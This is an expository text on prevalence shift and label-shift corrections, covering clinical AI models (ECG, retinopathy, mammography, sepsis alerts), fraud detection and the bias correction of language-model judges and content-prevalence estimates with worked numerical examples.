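EchoNext-Mini is a publicly released model that uses an electrocardiogram to estimate whether a patient has structural heart disease, such as a faulty valve or a weak heart muscle. It gives one score for each of 11 conditions and one for having any of them. Its developers trained it on patients from a New York hospital. Otabor, Hassan and colleagues applied it unchanged to 45,878 patients from a Boston hospital, whose records are in the public MIMIC-IV database (*Transportability of an artificial intelligence electrocardiography model for structural heart disease*, 2026).

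The scores for the 11 conditions were far too high. They averaged between 0.28 and 0.42, although the conditions affected between 0.6% and 22.4% of the Boston patients. The scores were just as inflated on the New York test set, so the change of hospital didn't cause this. Otabor and colleagues found the likely source in the constants in the model's final layer, which are nearly equal for all the conditions, although some conditions are more than sixty times as common as others in the training data. The scores behave roughly as if every condition affected half the patients.

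The log-odds correction for a new prevalence therefore applies, with 50% as the source prevalence. Otabor and colleagues added the log-odds of each condition's frequency in the New York training data, which the developers had published, and used no outcomes from Boston. On the New York test set, the gap between the average score and the true prevalence, averaged over the twelve outputs, fell from 0.251 to 0.014. Averaging the Boston results in the same way gives a fall from 0.270 to 0.023. Closing this gap is easier than achieving calibration at every score.

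They compared the correction with Platt scaling fitted on labelled Boston patients. The table shows five of the conditions. Brier skill measures the squared error of the scores. It is 1 for perfect scores, 0 for scores that give every patient the true prevalence, and negative for scores worse than that.

| Condition | Prevalence, New York | Prevalence, Boston | Brier skill, as released | With published frequencies | With Boston labels |
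|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aortic stenosis | 5.4% | 5.1% | −3.46 | 0.054 | 0.054 |
| Mitral regurgitation | 6.5% | 8.8% | −1.24 | 0.117 | 0.120 |
| High lung artery pressure | 12.9% | 10.8% | −0.96 | 0.052 | 0.095 |
| Right ventricular dysfunction | 8.0% | 5.8% | −2.08 | 0.038 | 0.135 |
| Fluid around the heart | 1.3% | 0.6% | −28.96 | −0.059 | 0.006 |

The correction that needed no local labels removed most of the error everywhere, and for several conditions it was as good as using local labels. It was clearly worse for the last three. For right ventricular dysfunction, the corrected scores still averaged 11.3% in Boston, nearly twice the true prevalence. A measure of leakage through the tricuspid valve was abnormal in 6.5% of New York patients and 12.7% of Boston patients, and its corrected scores were 3.6 points too low on average. In these cases the formula used New York's prevalence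 as the target instead of Boston's. Estimating Boston's prevalences from the unlabelled scores, for instance by expectation-maximisation, might have removed some of the remaining error, but Otabor and colleagues compared only the other two methods.

The success of the correction is weaker evidence about natural prevalence shift than it seems. Most of the error came from how the model had learned, and the share of patients with any structural heart disease was similar in the two hospitals, at 47% in Boston and 43% in New York. The patients differed more in age and race. Those in Boston were older, and 69% were white, compared with 29% in New York. Label shift alone can't change AUROC, so comparing AUROC between the hospitals helps to show whether the model behaved the same way within each class. For five of the 11 conditions, AUROC changed by no more than 0.010. It fell from 0.859 to 0.783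 for aortic stenosis and from 0.832 to 0.723 for leakage through the pulmonary valve, so label shift did not hold for these two conditions. The pulmonary valve result is less certain because very few New York test patients had the condition.

Differences between age groups at the Boston hospital support the same conclusion. The score for any structural heart disease had an AUROC of 0.773 in patients under 65, 32% of whom had such disease, and 0.732 in those aged 80 or more, 70% of whom did. Otabor and colleagues think a different mix of patients is the likely cause.

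### A retinopathy grader that stopped finding disease

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Boumeshed, Cherfa and colleagues (2026), in *A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading*, trained a model on eye photographs from one public collection, APTOS, to grade the disease, and tested it on another, Messidor-2. Positive images, those showing enough damage for a referral, made up 37% of the APTOS test images and 26% of Messidor-2, a modest prevalence shift.

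The last column of the table shows the results of applying the label shift methods to the move from APTOS to Messidor-2. These methods rebuild the confusion matrix from the sensitivity and specificity on the APTOS test set and the adjusted-count estimate of prevalence in Messidor-2.

| | APTOS | Messidor-2, true values | Messidor-2, predicted under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 37.4% | 26.2% | 6.4% |
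| Share flagged | 38.5% | 11.7% | 11.7% |
| Sensitivity | 0.927 | 0.350 | 0.927 |
| Specificity | 0.939 | 0.966 | 0.939 |
| Precision | 0.901 | 0.784 | 0.511 |
| Accuracy | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.938 |

The model missed about two of every three cases of referable disease in the new collection, but an analyst without labels would conclude that the disease was rare there and that the model was still 94% accurate. The check for compatibility with label shift would not have detected the problem, because a flagged share of 11.7% lies between the two APTOS rates of 6.1% and 92.7%.

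The change in prevalence can't explain this, and a prevalence correction can't repair it. Prevalence fell, so the log-odds formula would lower the scores further and the model would flag even fewer cases. Boumeshed and colleagues also found that the threshold with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity was 0.187 on APTOS and 0.007 on Messidor-2. That threshold doesn't depend on prevalence, so label shift alone would not have moved it.

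Choosing a new threshold with Messidor-2 labels raised sensitivity to 67.6% but lowered specificity to 77.7%. Changing the threshold couldn't restore the original performance because the model's ranking had deteriorated, with AUROC falling from 0.984 to 0.795. Boumeshed and colleagues trained the model four times with different random starting points. All four runs did almost equally well on APTOS, but their sensitivity on Messidor-2 ranged from 16.0% to 35.0%, so the figures in the table come from the best run.

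Some of the loss depended on image processing. When Boumeshed and colleagues skipped a contrast adjustment on the new images that they had applied to the training images, sensitivity fell further, to 21.9%. They couldn't separate the remaining causes, which may include the cameras, the patients, the small model's limited capacity and differences in how the two collections define the grades. Different grade definitions would be a concept shift, and the other causes would mostly change what the images in each class look like.

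### Moving thresholds in breast screening

Screening programmes have far lower prevalence, so the number of alerts depends almost entirely on the scores of healthy people. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran a Google system at 12 London screening sites between November 2023 and February 2024, where it read 9,266 women's mammograms without influencing their care. The researchers had set its threshold on older data, mostly from 2016.

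After about two weeks, the system was calling back 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human reader. Kelly and colleagues then chose stricter thresholds, which lowered the system's callback rates to 6.7% and 10.0%. Its AUROC was 0.98 on both the old and the new data, so its ranking of cases had not deteriorated.

A rise in cancer can't have caused so many alerts. In the earlier data, the system flagged 5.9% of the women in whom screening found no cancer. At that rate, it would have flagged only 7.4% of women even if prevalence had doubled from 0.8% to 1.6% and the system had caught every cancer. The adjusted count, which counts the extra flags as disease, would give a prevalence of about 7%, whereas screening found cancer in 0.79% of the women.

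The scores of healthy women had probably shifted upwards. Kelly and colleagues point to newer mammography machines as one source. In the earlier data, the system called back 10.9% of women imaged on a newer model and 6.3% of those imaged on the previous one. They also found that the human readers had changed their habits and that the mix of cases varied from week to week. Because the new scores still ranked the women well, a new threshold was a reasonable remedy, unlike in the retinopathy study. It didn't completely restore the intended behaviour, since the second service still exceeded its human reader by more than the researchers' two-point limit.

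In the breast study, sensitivity also depended heavily on which cancers counted as positives. The system's sensitivity in the older data was 0.913 when Kelly and colleagues counted only the cancers that screening had found at the time, but 0.541 when they added those that appeared before the next screening round or were found at it. The women, images and threshold were the same, and specificity hardly changed. Prevalence rose from 0.8% to 1.7% because the definition of a positive changed, which is a concept shift. The added cancers were harder to see, and the system caught only a quarter of them.

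### Precision and subtle disease in the Barrett's competition

In the competition on Barrett's oesophagus, the best precision at 90% recall was 0.035 once the organisers imposed a ratio of one positive to 100 negatives. The data also contained a natural shift. The training images came from two Dutch medical centres and the test images from 12, and some training images contained traces of anonymisation software that the test images did not. Jaspers and colleagues report that one team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 on the team's held-out training images but 0.771 on the organisers' separate development set. Prevalence can't explain that gap, so it must come from differences in the images, from overfitting or from chance, as there were few positives.

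Recall also depends on lesion severity. In the examples that Jaspers and colleagues show, all 11 teams detected the advanced lesions, but most struggled with the faintest ones. The study's resampling changed the number of positives but kept the same mix of subtle and obvious lesions. If routine surveillance finds a larger share of subtle lesions than the test set contains, as seems plausible in patients who have regular examinations, a threshold that gave 90% recall in the competition would give less in the clinic, which would reduce precision further.

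### Alerts that changed meaning

A classifier can also change the prevalence of the class it detects. One developer of a fraud detector reported that it worked so well that most fraudsters gave up, and illustrated the effect on precision with invented round numbers. In the example, 10% of transactions were fraudulent at first, and the detector had 50% precision and 50% recall. Of every 1,000 transactions, it flagged 50 of the 100 frauds and 50 of the 900 legitimate ones. After fraud fell to 1%, it flagged 5 of the 10 frauds and about 55 of the 990 legitimate transactions, so precision dropped to 8%.

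The shift in these numbers is a pure label shift, with a likelihood ratio of 9 before and after, so the odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the new precision exactly. The number of honest customers the detector wrongly flags barely changes, from 50 to 55 per 1,000 transactions. A manager who looked only at precision would think the detector had broken and might switch it off, which could bring the fraudsters back.

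The developer's numbers assume that the remaining fraudsters look like the ones who left, which is doubtful for real fraud. A detector drives away the people it catches, so those who stay are more likely to be the ones it misses. Recall would then fall along with prevalence, and the adjusted count would miss some of the remaining fraud. The developer allowed for such changes in a later method that estimates the new prevalence and a new distribution of fraud scores together. In trials on simulated data, allowing the distribution to change generally made the prevalence estimate less accurate but the scores better calibrated.

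The type of shift affecting hospital sepsis alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic is harder to identify. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and many American hospitals use software that warns staff when a patient's records suggest it. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the University of Michigan's hospital switched off one such model in April 2020 because of spurious alerts. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the first Covid patients while the number of patients in the hospitals fell by 35%, so alerts per patient more than doubled.

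Label shift would explain this if sepsis had become much more common and looked the same as before. But Covid causes fever and rapid breathing, as bacterial sepsis does, so many patients without bacterial sepsis would have begun to resemble those with it, which lowers specificity. Hospitals had also postponed planned operations, which removed many healthier patients and would have raised alerts per patient even if the model had treated every individual as before.

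Whether an alert is correct also depends on how the hospital defines the positive class. Severe Covid can count as sepsis if any infection qualifies, but not if the hospital is looking for bacterial infections that need antibiotics. A hospital can't tell from alert counts which of these changes mattered most. It would have to review a random sample of the flagged patients, and some of the unflagged ones, against one fixed definition.

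## Language models as judges and detectors of rare events

Reviewing cases by hand against a fixed definition is slow and expensive, so many organisations now use a language model instead. AI developers do this most often when they test a new model. A second model, the judge, marks each answer correct or incorrect, and the developers report the share marked correct.

A judge of this kind is a classifier that takes an answer as input and treats "correct" as the positive class. Its sensitivity is the share of correct answers it passes, and its specificity is the share of wrong answers it fails. The developers want to know the tested model's true pass rate, which is the prevalence of correct answers. This prevalence is higher for a better model, so comparing two models with the same judge means using one classifier at two prevalences.

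### Why the judge shrinks the gap between models

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8. Model A answers 80% of the questions correctly, and model B answers 95% correctly.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Correct answers that the judge passes | 0.72 | 0.855 |
| Wrong answers that the judge passes | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Reported pass rate | 0.76 | 0.865 |
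| Share of failed answers that are really correct | 33% | 70% |

The judge passes 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, so each extra point of true pass rate adds only 0.7 points to the reported rate. A true gap of 15 points between the models is therefore reported as 10.5 points, and testing them on more questions doesn't change this. The factor of 0.7 is sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, which is also the denominator of the adjusted count.

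The judge's false passes and false fails cancel out when the true pass rate is two thirds, but a model that answered only 20% of the questions correctly would score 34%.

The last row matters to developers who read the failed answers to find out what to fix. Model B makes few mistakes, so most of the answers the judge fails are correct, just as a positive test for a rare disease is usually wrong.

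### Two corrections

Both corrections need some answers that both people and the judge have graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the human grades to measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity and then apply the adjusted count. This gives (0.76 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.80 for model A and (0.865 − 0.2) / 0.7 = 0.95 for model B. Lee and colleagues consider it reasonable to use the same sensitivity and specificity for new answers, because the judge and its prompt stay the same.

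Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes no assumption about how the judge errs. People grade a random sample of the tested model's own answers, and the analyst subtracts the judge's average error on that sample from the judge's average score over all the answers. The judge's pass rate on model A's answers is 4 points below the human pass rate, so the estimate is 0.76 + 0.04 = 0.80. For model B it is 8.5 points below, so the estimate is 0.865 + 0.085 = 0.95.

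The difference between the methods shows when people have graded only model A's answers and the analyst reuses the result for model B:

| Quantity carried over from A to B | Estimate for B (truth 0.95) |
|---|---|
| The judge's sensitivity and specificity (adjusted count) | 0.95 |
| The judge's average error (PPI) | 0.905 |
| The share of correct answers among passes and among fails | 0.864 |

PPI adds 4 points to both models here, so the gap stays at 10.5 points. The last method assumes that a pass means the same thing whichever model wrote the answer, which is false when the prevalence changes. In a simulation, Lee and colleagues held the true pass rate of the test answers at 50% and varied the rate for the human-graded answers from 25% to 75%. Only the adjusted count stayed unbiased. The simulation kept sensitivity and specificity fixed, as do experiments that resample each class at random,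 so it confirms the algebra but doesn't test whether sensitivity and specificity stay fixed in practice.

### How many human grades each method needs

If people grade a random sample of the tested model's own answers, both corrections are valid and the better one is the one with the smaller error. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that in large samples PPI's variance is never larger than the adjusted count's, and is equal only if the judge is perfect. They recommend a refinement called PPI++:

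estimate = human pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on ungraded answers − judge's pass rate on graded answers)

With λ = 1 this is ordinary PPI, and with λ = 0 it doesn't use the judge's verdicts. PPI++ uses the λ that gives the smallest variance, and for yes/no verdicts no other method does better in large samples. The table gives the standard errors for the example judge, in percentage points, with 200 human-graded answers and an unlimited number graded by the judge.

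| Method | Model A (0.80) | Model B (0.95) |
|---|---|---|
| Human grades alone | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Adjusted count | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| PPI | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| PPI++ | 2.1 | 1.4 |

For model B, the adjusted count has twice the error of an estimate that ignores the judge. PPI++ avoids this by lowering λ from 0.61 to 0.28, but the judge then improves its estimate only slightly.

Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. By their formula, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs both to be above about 0.85 before the adjusted count can beat the human grades alone, even at the most favourable pass rate. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers. None was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 was among the closest. GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. The correction did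 remove most of the bias on the Arena data. When GPT-4.1-mini was the judge and a tenth of the comparisons served as the human-graded set, the 95% intervals for six models' win rates contained the true rate 95% to 99% of the time.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also used Arena data, comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. For each pair of models, they kept the human votes for a random tenth of the 414 to 494 comparisons, and repeated this 1,000 times with two judges. Youden's J ranged from 0.14 to 0.46. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for PPI and 76 to 96 for the adjusted count. Intervals based on the judges' raw verdicts were narrow, but for some pairs they never contained the true win rate. By the usual formula, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would give an interval 24 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak were hardly worth using.

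With few human grades, an analyst can also estimate the pass rate and the judge's error rates together, keeping each error rate within a range that is plausible given those grades. This method, from *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026), adds some bias but reduces variance. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9%, or about 30% with separate error rates for groups of answers on which the judge was more or less confident. The gains were largest when human grades were scarcest.

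### When a judge treats two models differently

The adjusted count is attractive mainly because one set of human grades could serve for every later model. But the judge's error rates may depend on which model wrote the answer. A stronger model's mistakes may be more convincing, just as faint lesions are harder to see than advanced ones. The correction divides any resulting error in the pass rate by Youden's J. If the judge passes 2 percentage points more of a model's answers than it would at its measured error rates, the corrected rate is 2.9 points too high when J is 0.7 and 20 points too high when J is 0.1.

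*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports errors of this size on real data. It compares Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning with known answers. The table shows Gemma's lead, in percentage points, with Mistral Large as the judge.

| | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
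| Adjusted count, one set of error rates for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Adjusted count, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate grades | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, the adjusted count with shared error rates put Gemma far behind Qwen, with a 95% interval from −49 to −19 points, although Gemma was ahead. The judge's Youden's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's. Using separate error rates for each model gave an interval from −64 to +53, too wide to show which model was ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead by 10 points, and its interval also excluded the true lead. The results followed the same pattern with a second judge, Gemma 4 31B.

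Fiedler recommends publishing the judge's sensitivity, specificity and J for each model, and the difference in J between models, all with confidence intervals. This would have caught the biology failure but not the mathematics failure, where the interval for the difference in J included zero and the shared correction still put the wrong model ahead. It also requires human grades for every model, so sharing a correction saves much less grading. PPI++ with fresh grades for each model therefore seems the better default for comparisons, unless earlier work has shown that the judge has similar error rates on those models.

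### A reported rate of zero

No correction works if the classifier's output doesn't depend on the truth. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) used simulated conversations to study a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a Singapore coffee brand. An automatic gate passed or failed each conversation, and people read the full transcripts. In one batch, the reviewers identified nine recurring problems, and the gate had caught two of them. In a batch of 100 conversations, they confirmed 23 defects, but the gate failed none of the conversations. Over all batches, the gate caught about 18% of the recurring problems.

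When a gate reports a rate of zero, the adjusted count gives an estimate of zero if the gate's specificity is perfect and a negative estimate if it is lower. Zhang, Wang and Lei conclude that a gate that flags nothing can't put any limit on the true rate, which is right for this gate but not in general. If a gate known to catch 20% of bad conversations flagged none out of 100, the true rate would be below about 15% with 95% confidence. But this gate failed a conversation only when the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule. It didn't use the judge's quality scores, so its sensitivity to most of the defects was effectively zero, and so was Youden's J.

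The judge flagged far more possible bugs than the gate did. It wrote a note about a possible bug in 125 of 220 conversations, and 114 of those notes concerned the shopping cart or order confirmation. It scored 113 of the 114 under "brand voice" because its form had only three categories and none of them fitted. The "one in five" figure therefore describes the gate rather than the language model. Nobody measured the judge's specificity, so the number of correct notes is unknown.

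The study also shows roughly how much to correct a gate's reported rate when that rate is above zero. With a sensitivity of 0.20 and perfect specificity, a reported rate of 10% implies a true rate of 50%. With a specificity of 0.95, the same reported rate implies a true rate of 33%.

All these corrections assume the human verdicts are correct. Two people independently checked 80 of the conversations for defects and agreed on 72. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, with 8 flagged by both, so each probably missed some.

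### Multicalibration and the opposite assumption

Error rates can differ between populations because the mix of inputs differs. In *Unbiased Prevalence Estimation with Multicalibrated LLMs*, Linder, Leeper and colleagues (2026) show that corrections based on known error rates fail under covariate shift. They propose multicalibration, which requires scores to be calibrated within many groups of inputs as well as overall. They then average the corrected scores to estimate prevalence.

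Suppose a language model gives a score of 0.5 to every political text in a collection that is half speeches and half social media posts, and 70% of the speeches and 30% of the posts belong to the category of interest. The score is calibrated overall, since half of all the texts belong. In a second collection, 80% of the texts are posts, so the true prevalence is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 70% = 38%. With ordinary calibration, the estimated prevalence is still 50%. Multicalibration gives speeches a score of 0.7 and posts 0.3, so the estimate is 38%.

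In a simulation, the bias of the standard methods grew with the size of the shift, while the bias of the multicalibrated estimate stayed close to zero. Multicalibration also substantially reduced the bias when Linder and colleagues estimated employment in different US states from census survey data, and when they used a language model to classify political texts from four countries. Linder and colleagues warn that the labelled data must cover the main features on which the populations differ. In the example, the method fails if nobody recorded whether a text was a speech or a post.

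The method relies on a stable P(Y | X), so it does not correct for label shift. In the running example, where the flag is the only input, it would do no better than averaging the source scores. Simulations in *Calibrate-Extrapolate* show that two other estimators are likewise accurate only when their own stability assumptions hold.

Language model judges are an unusual case because whether an answer is correct depends only on the question and the answer. If X is the full text of both and people's standards don't change, P(Y | X) is the same for every model, so covariate shift holds. But analysts can calibrate only on a few features, such as topic, length and the judge's verdict. Model B's answers are more often correct than model A's even among answers that share those features, so a correction learned on A's answers would underestimate B's rate of correct answers. With the verdict as the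 only feature, the estimate for B is the 0.864 calculated earlier.

The technique may be more useful for reducing a judge's bias than for estimating prevalence. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) applies it to judges that choose between two answers, and requires the judge's errors to average to zero within each group at every level of confidence. This reduced known biases and made the judge more accurate on five benchmark data sets.

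### Rare content and rare conversations

A pass rate is usually far from 0%, but the share of harmful content on a platform is usually very close to it, so small errors in specificity dominate the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to content that breaks a given rule. A random sample would contain few violations, so the system samples popular posts and posts with high risk scores more often. A language model labels the sampled posts, and the system weights each one to correct for the uneven sampling. If the risk scores become less accurate, the estimate becomes less precise but not biased.

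The weights don't remove the language model's own errors. Dobi and colleagues describe the adjusted count as an optional step. In production they omit it to keep the measure simple, and instead monitor the labeller's sensitivity and false positive rate. As long as those rates stay constant, the unadjusted measure can show whether violations are rising or falling, but it understates relative changes. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.9, the false positive rate is 0.1% and the true prevalence falls by half, from 0.1% to 0.05%. The reported figure falls from 0.19% to 0.145%, a drop of only 24%.

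OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), published that October, contains estimates for even rarer events:

| Sign in a conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Possible suicidal planning or intent (for messages, also suicidal thoughts) | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

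Some users and messages count in more than one row. OpenAI warns that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can greatly affect the figures. It also says that the estimates "may change materially" and that later figures may not be comparable. In a footnote, the company says it has to accept some false positives to detect enough real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

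The post doesn't include the sensitivity or false positive rate of OpenAI's detection system, and it is unclear from the post whether the estimates are corrected for them. The next table shows the true share of messages at three possible false positive rates, assuming that the estimates are the uncorrected shares of messages flagged and that the sensitivity is 0.9.

| Reported share of messages | No false positives | 0.005% | 0.01% |
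|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (psychosis or mania) | 0.011% | 0.0056% | 0 |
| 0.03% (emotional attachment) | 0.033% | 0.028% | 0.022% |
| 0.05% (suicidal thoughts or intent) | 0.056% | 0.050% | 0.044% |

One false alarm in 10,000 ordinary messages would account for the entire 0.01% reported for psychosis and mania. The reported figure could also be too low, since with no false positives and a sensitivity of 0.5, the true share would be 0.02%.

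False positives accumulate when flagged messages are used to count users. If one flagged message is enough to count a user, and each user sends 50 messages a week, a false positive rate of 0.001% per message would wrongly count about 0.05% of users each week. That is equal to more than two-thirds of the 0.07% that OpenAI reports for psychosis and mania.

OpenAI's tests of how its models respond can't settle these questions. OpenAI built the tests from conversations that its models handled badly, and it states in an addendum to the GPT-5 system card that the error rates don't represent average traffic. The test conversations are also harder than ordinary ones of the same kind, so reweighting the classes to correct for prevalence would not convert the test error rates into rates for average traffic. In May 2026 OpenAI reported on newer measures that help ChatGPT use earlier context in high-risk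 conversations, and again tested them on challenging cases. Such tests measure the quality of the responses and can't show whether these conversations have become more common.

Prevalence can be checked directly, but detected cases are much easier to count than missed ones. Clinicians can read a few hundred randomly chosen flagged messages. The share they confirm, multiplied by the share of all messages that were flagged, gives the rate of detected cases whatever the false positive rate is. This takes less work than ruling out a false positive rate of 0.01% with 95% confidence, which requires about 30,000 ordinary messages without a single false alarm. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a true share of 0.011%, the system would miss about one case in every 90,000 messages, so a random sample of 100,000 unflagged messages would contain about one missed case.
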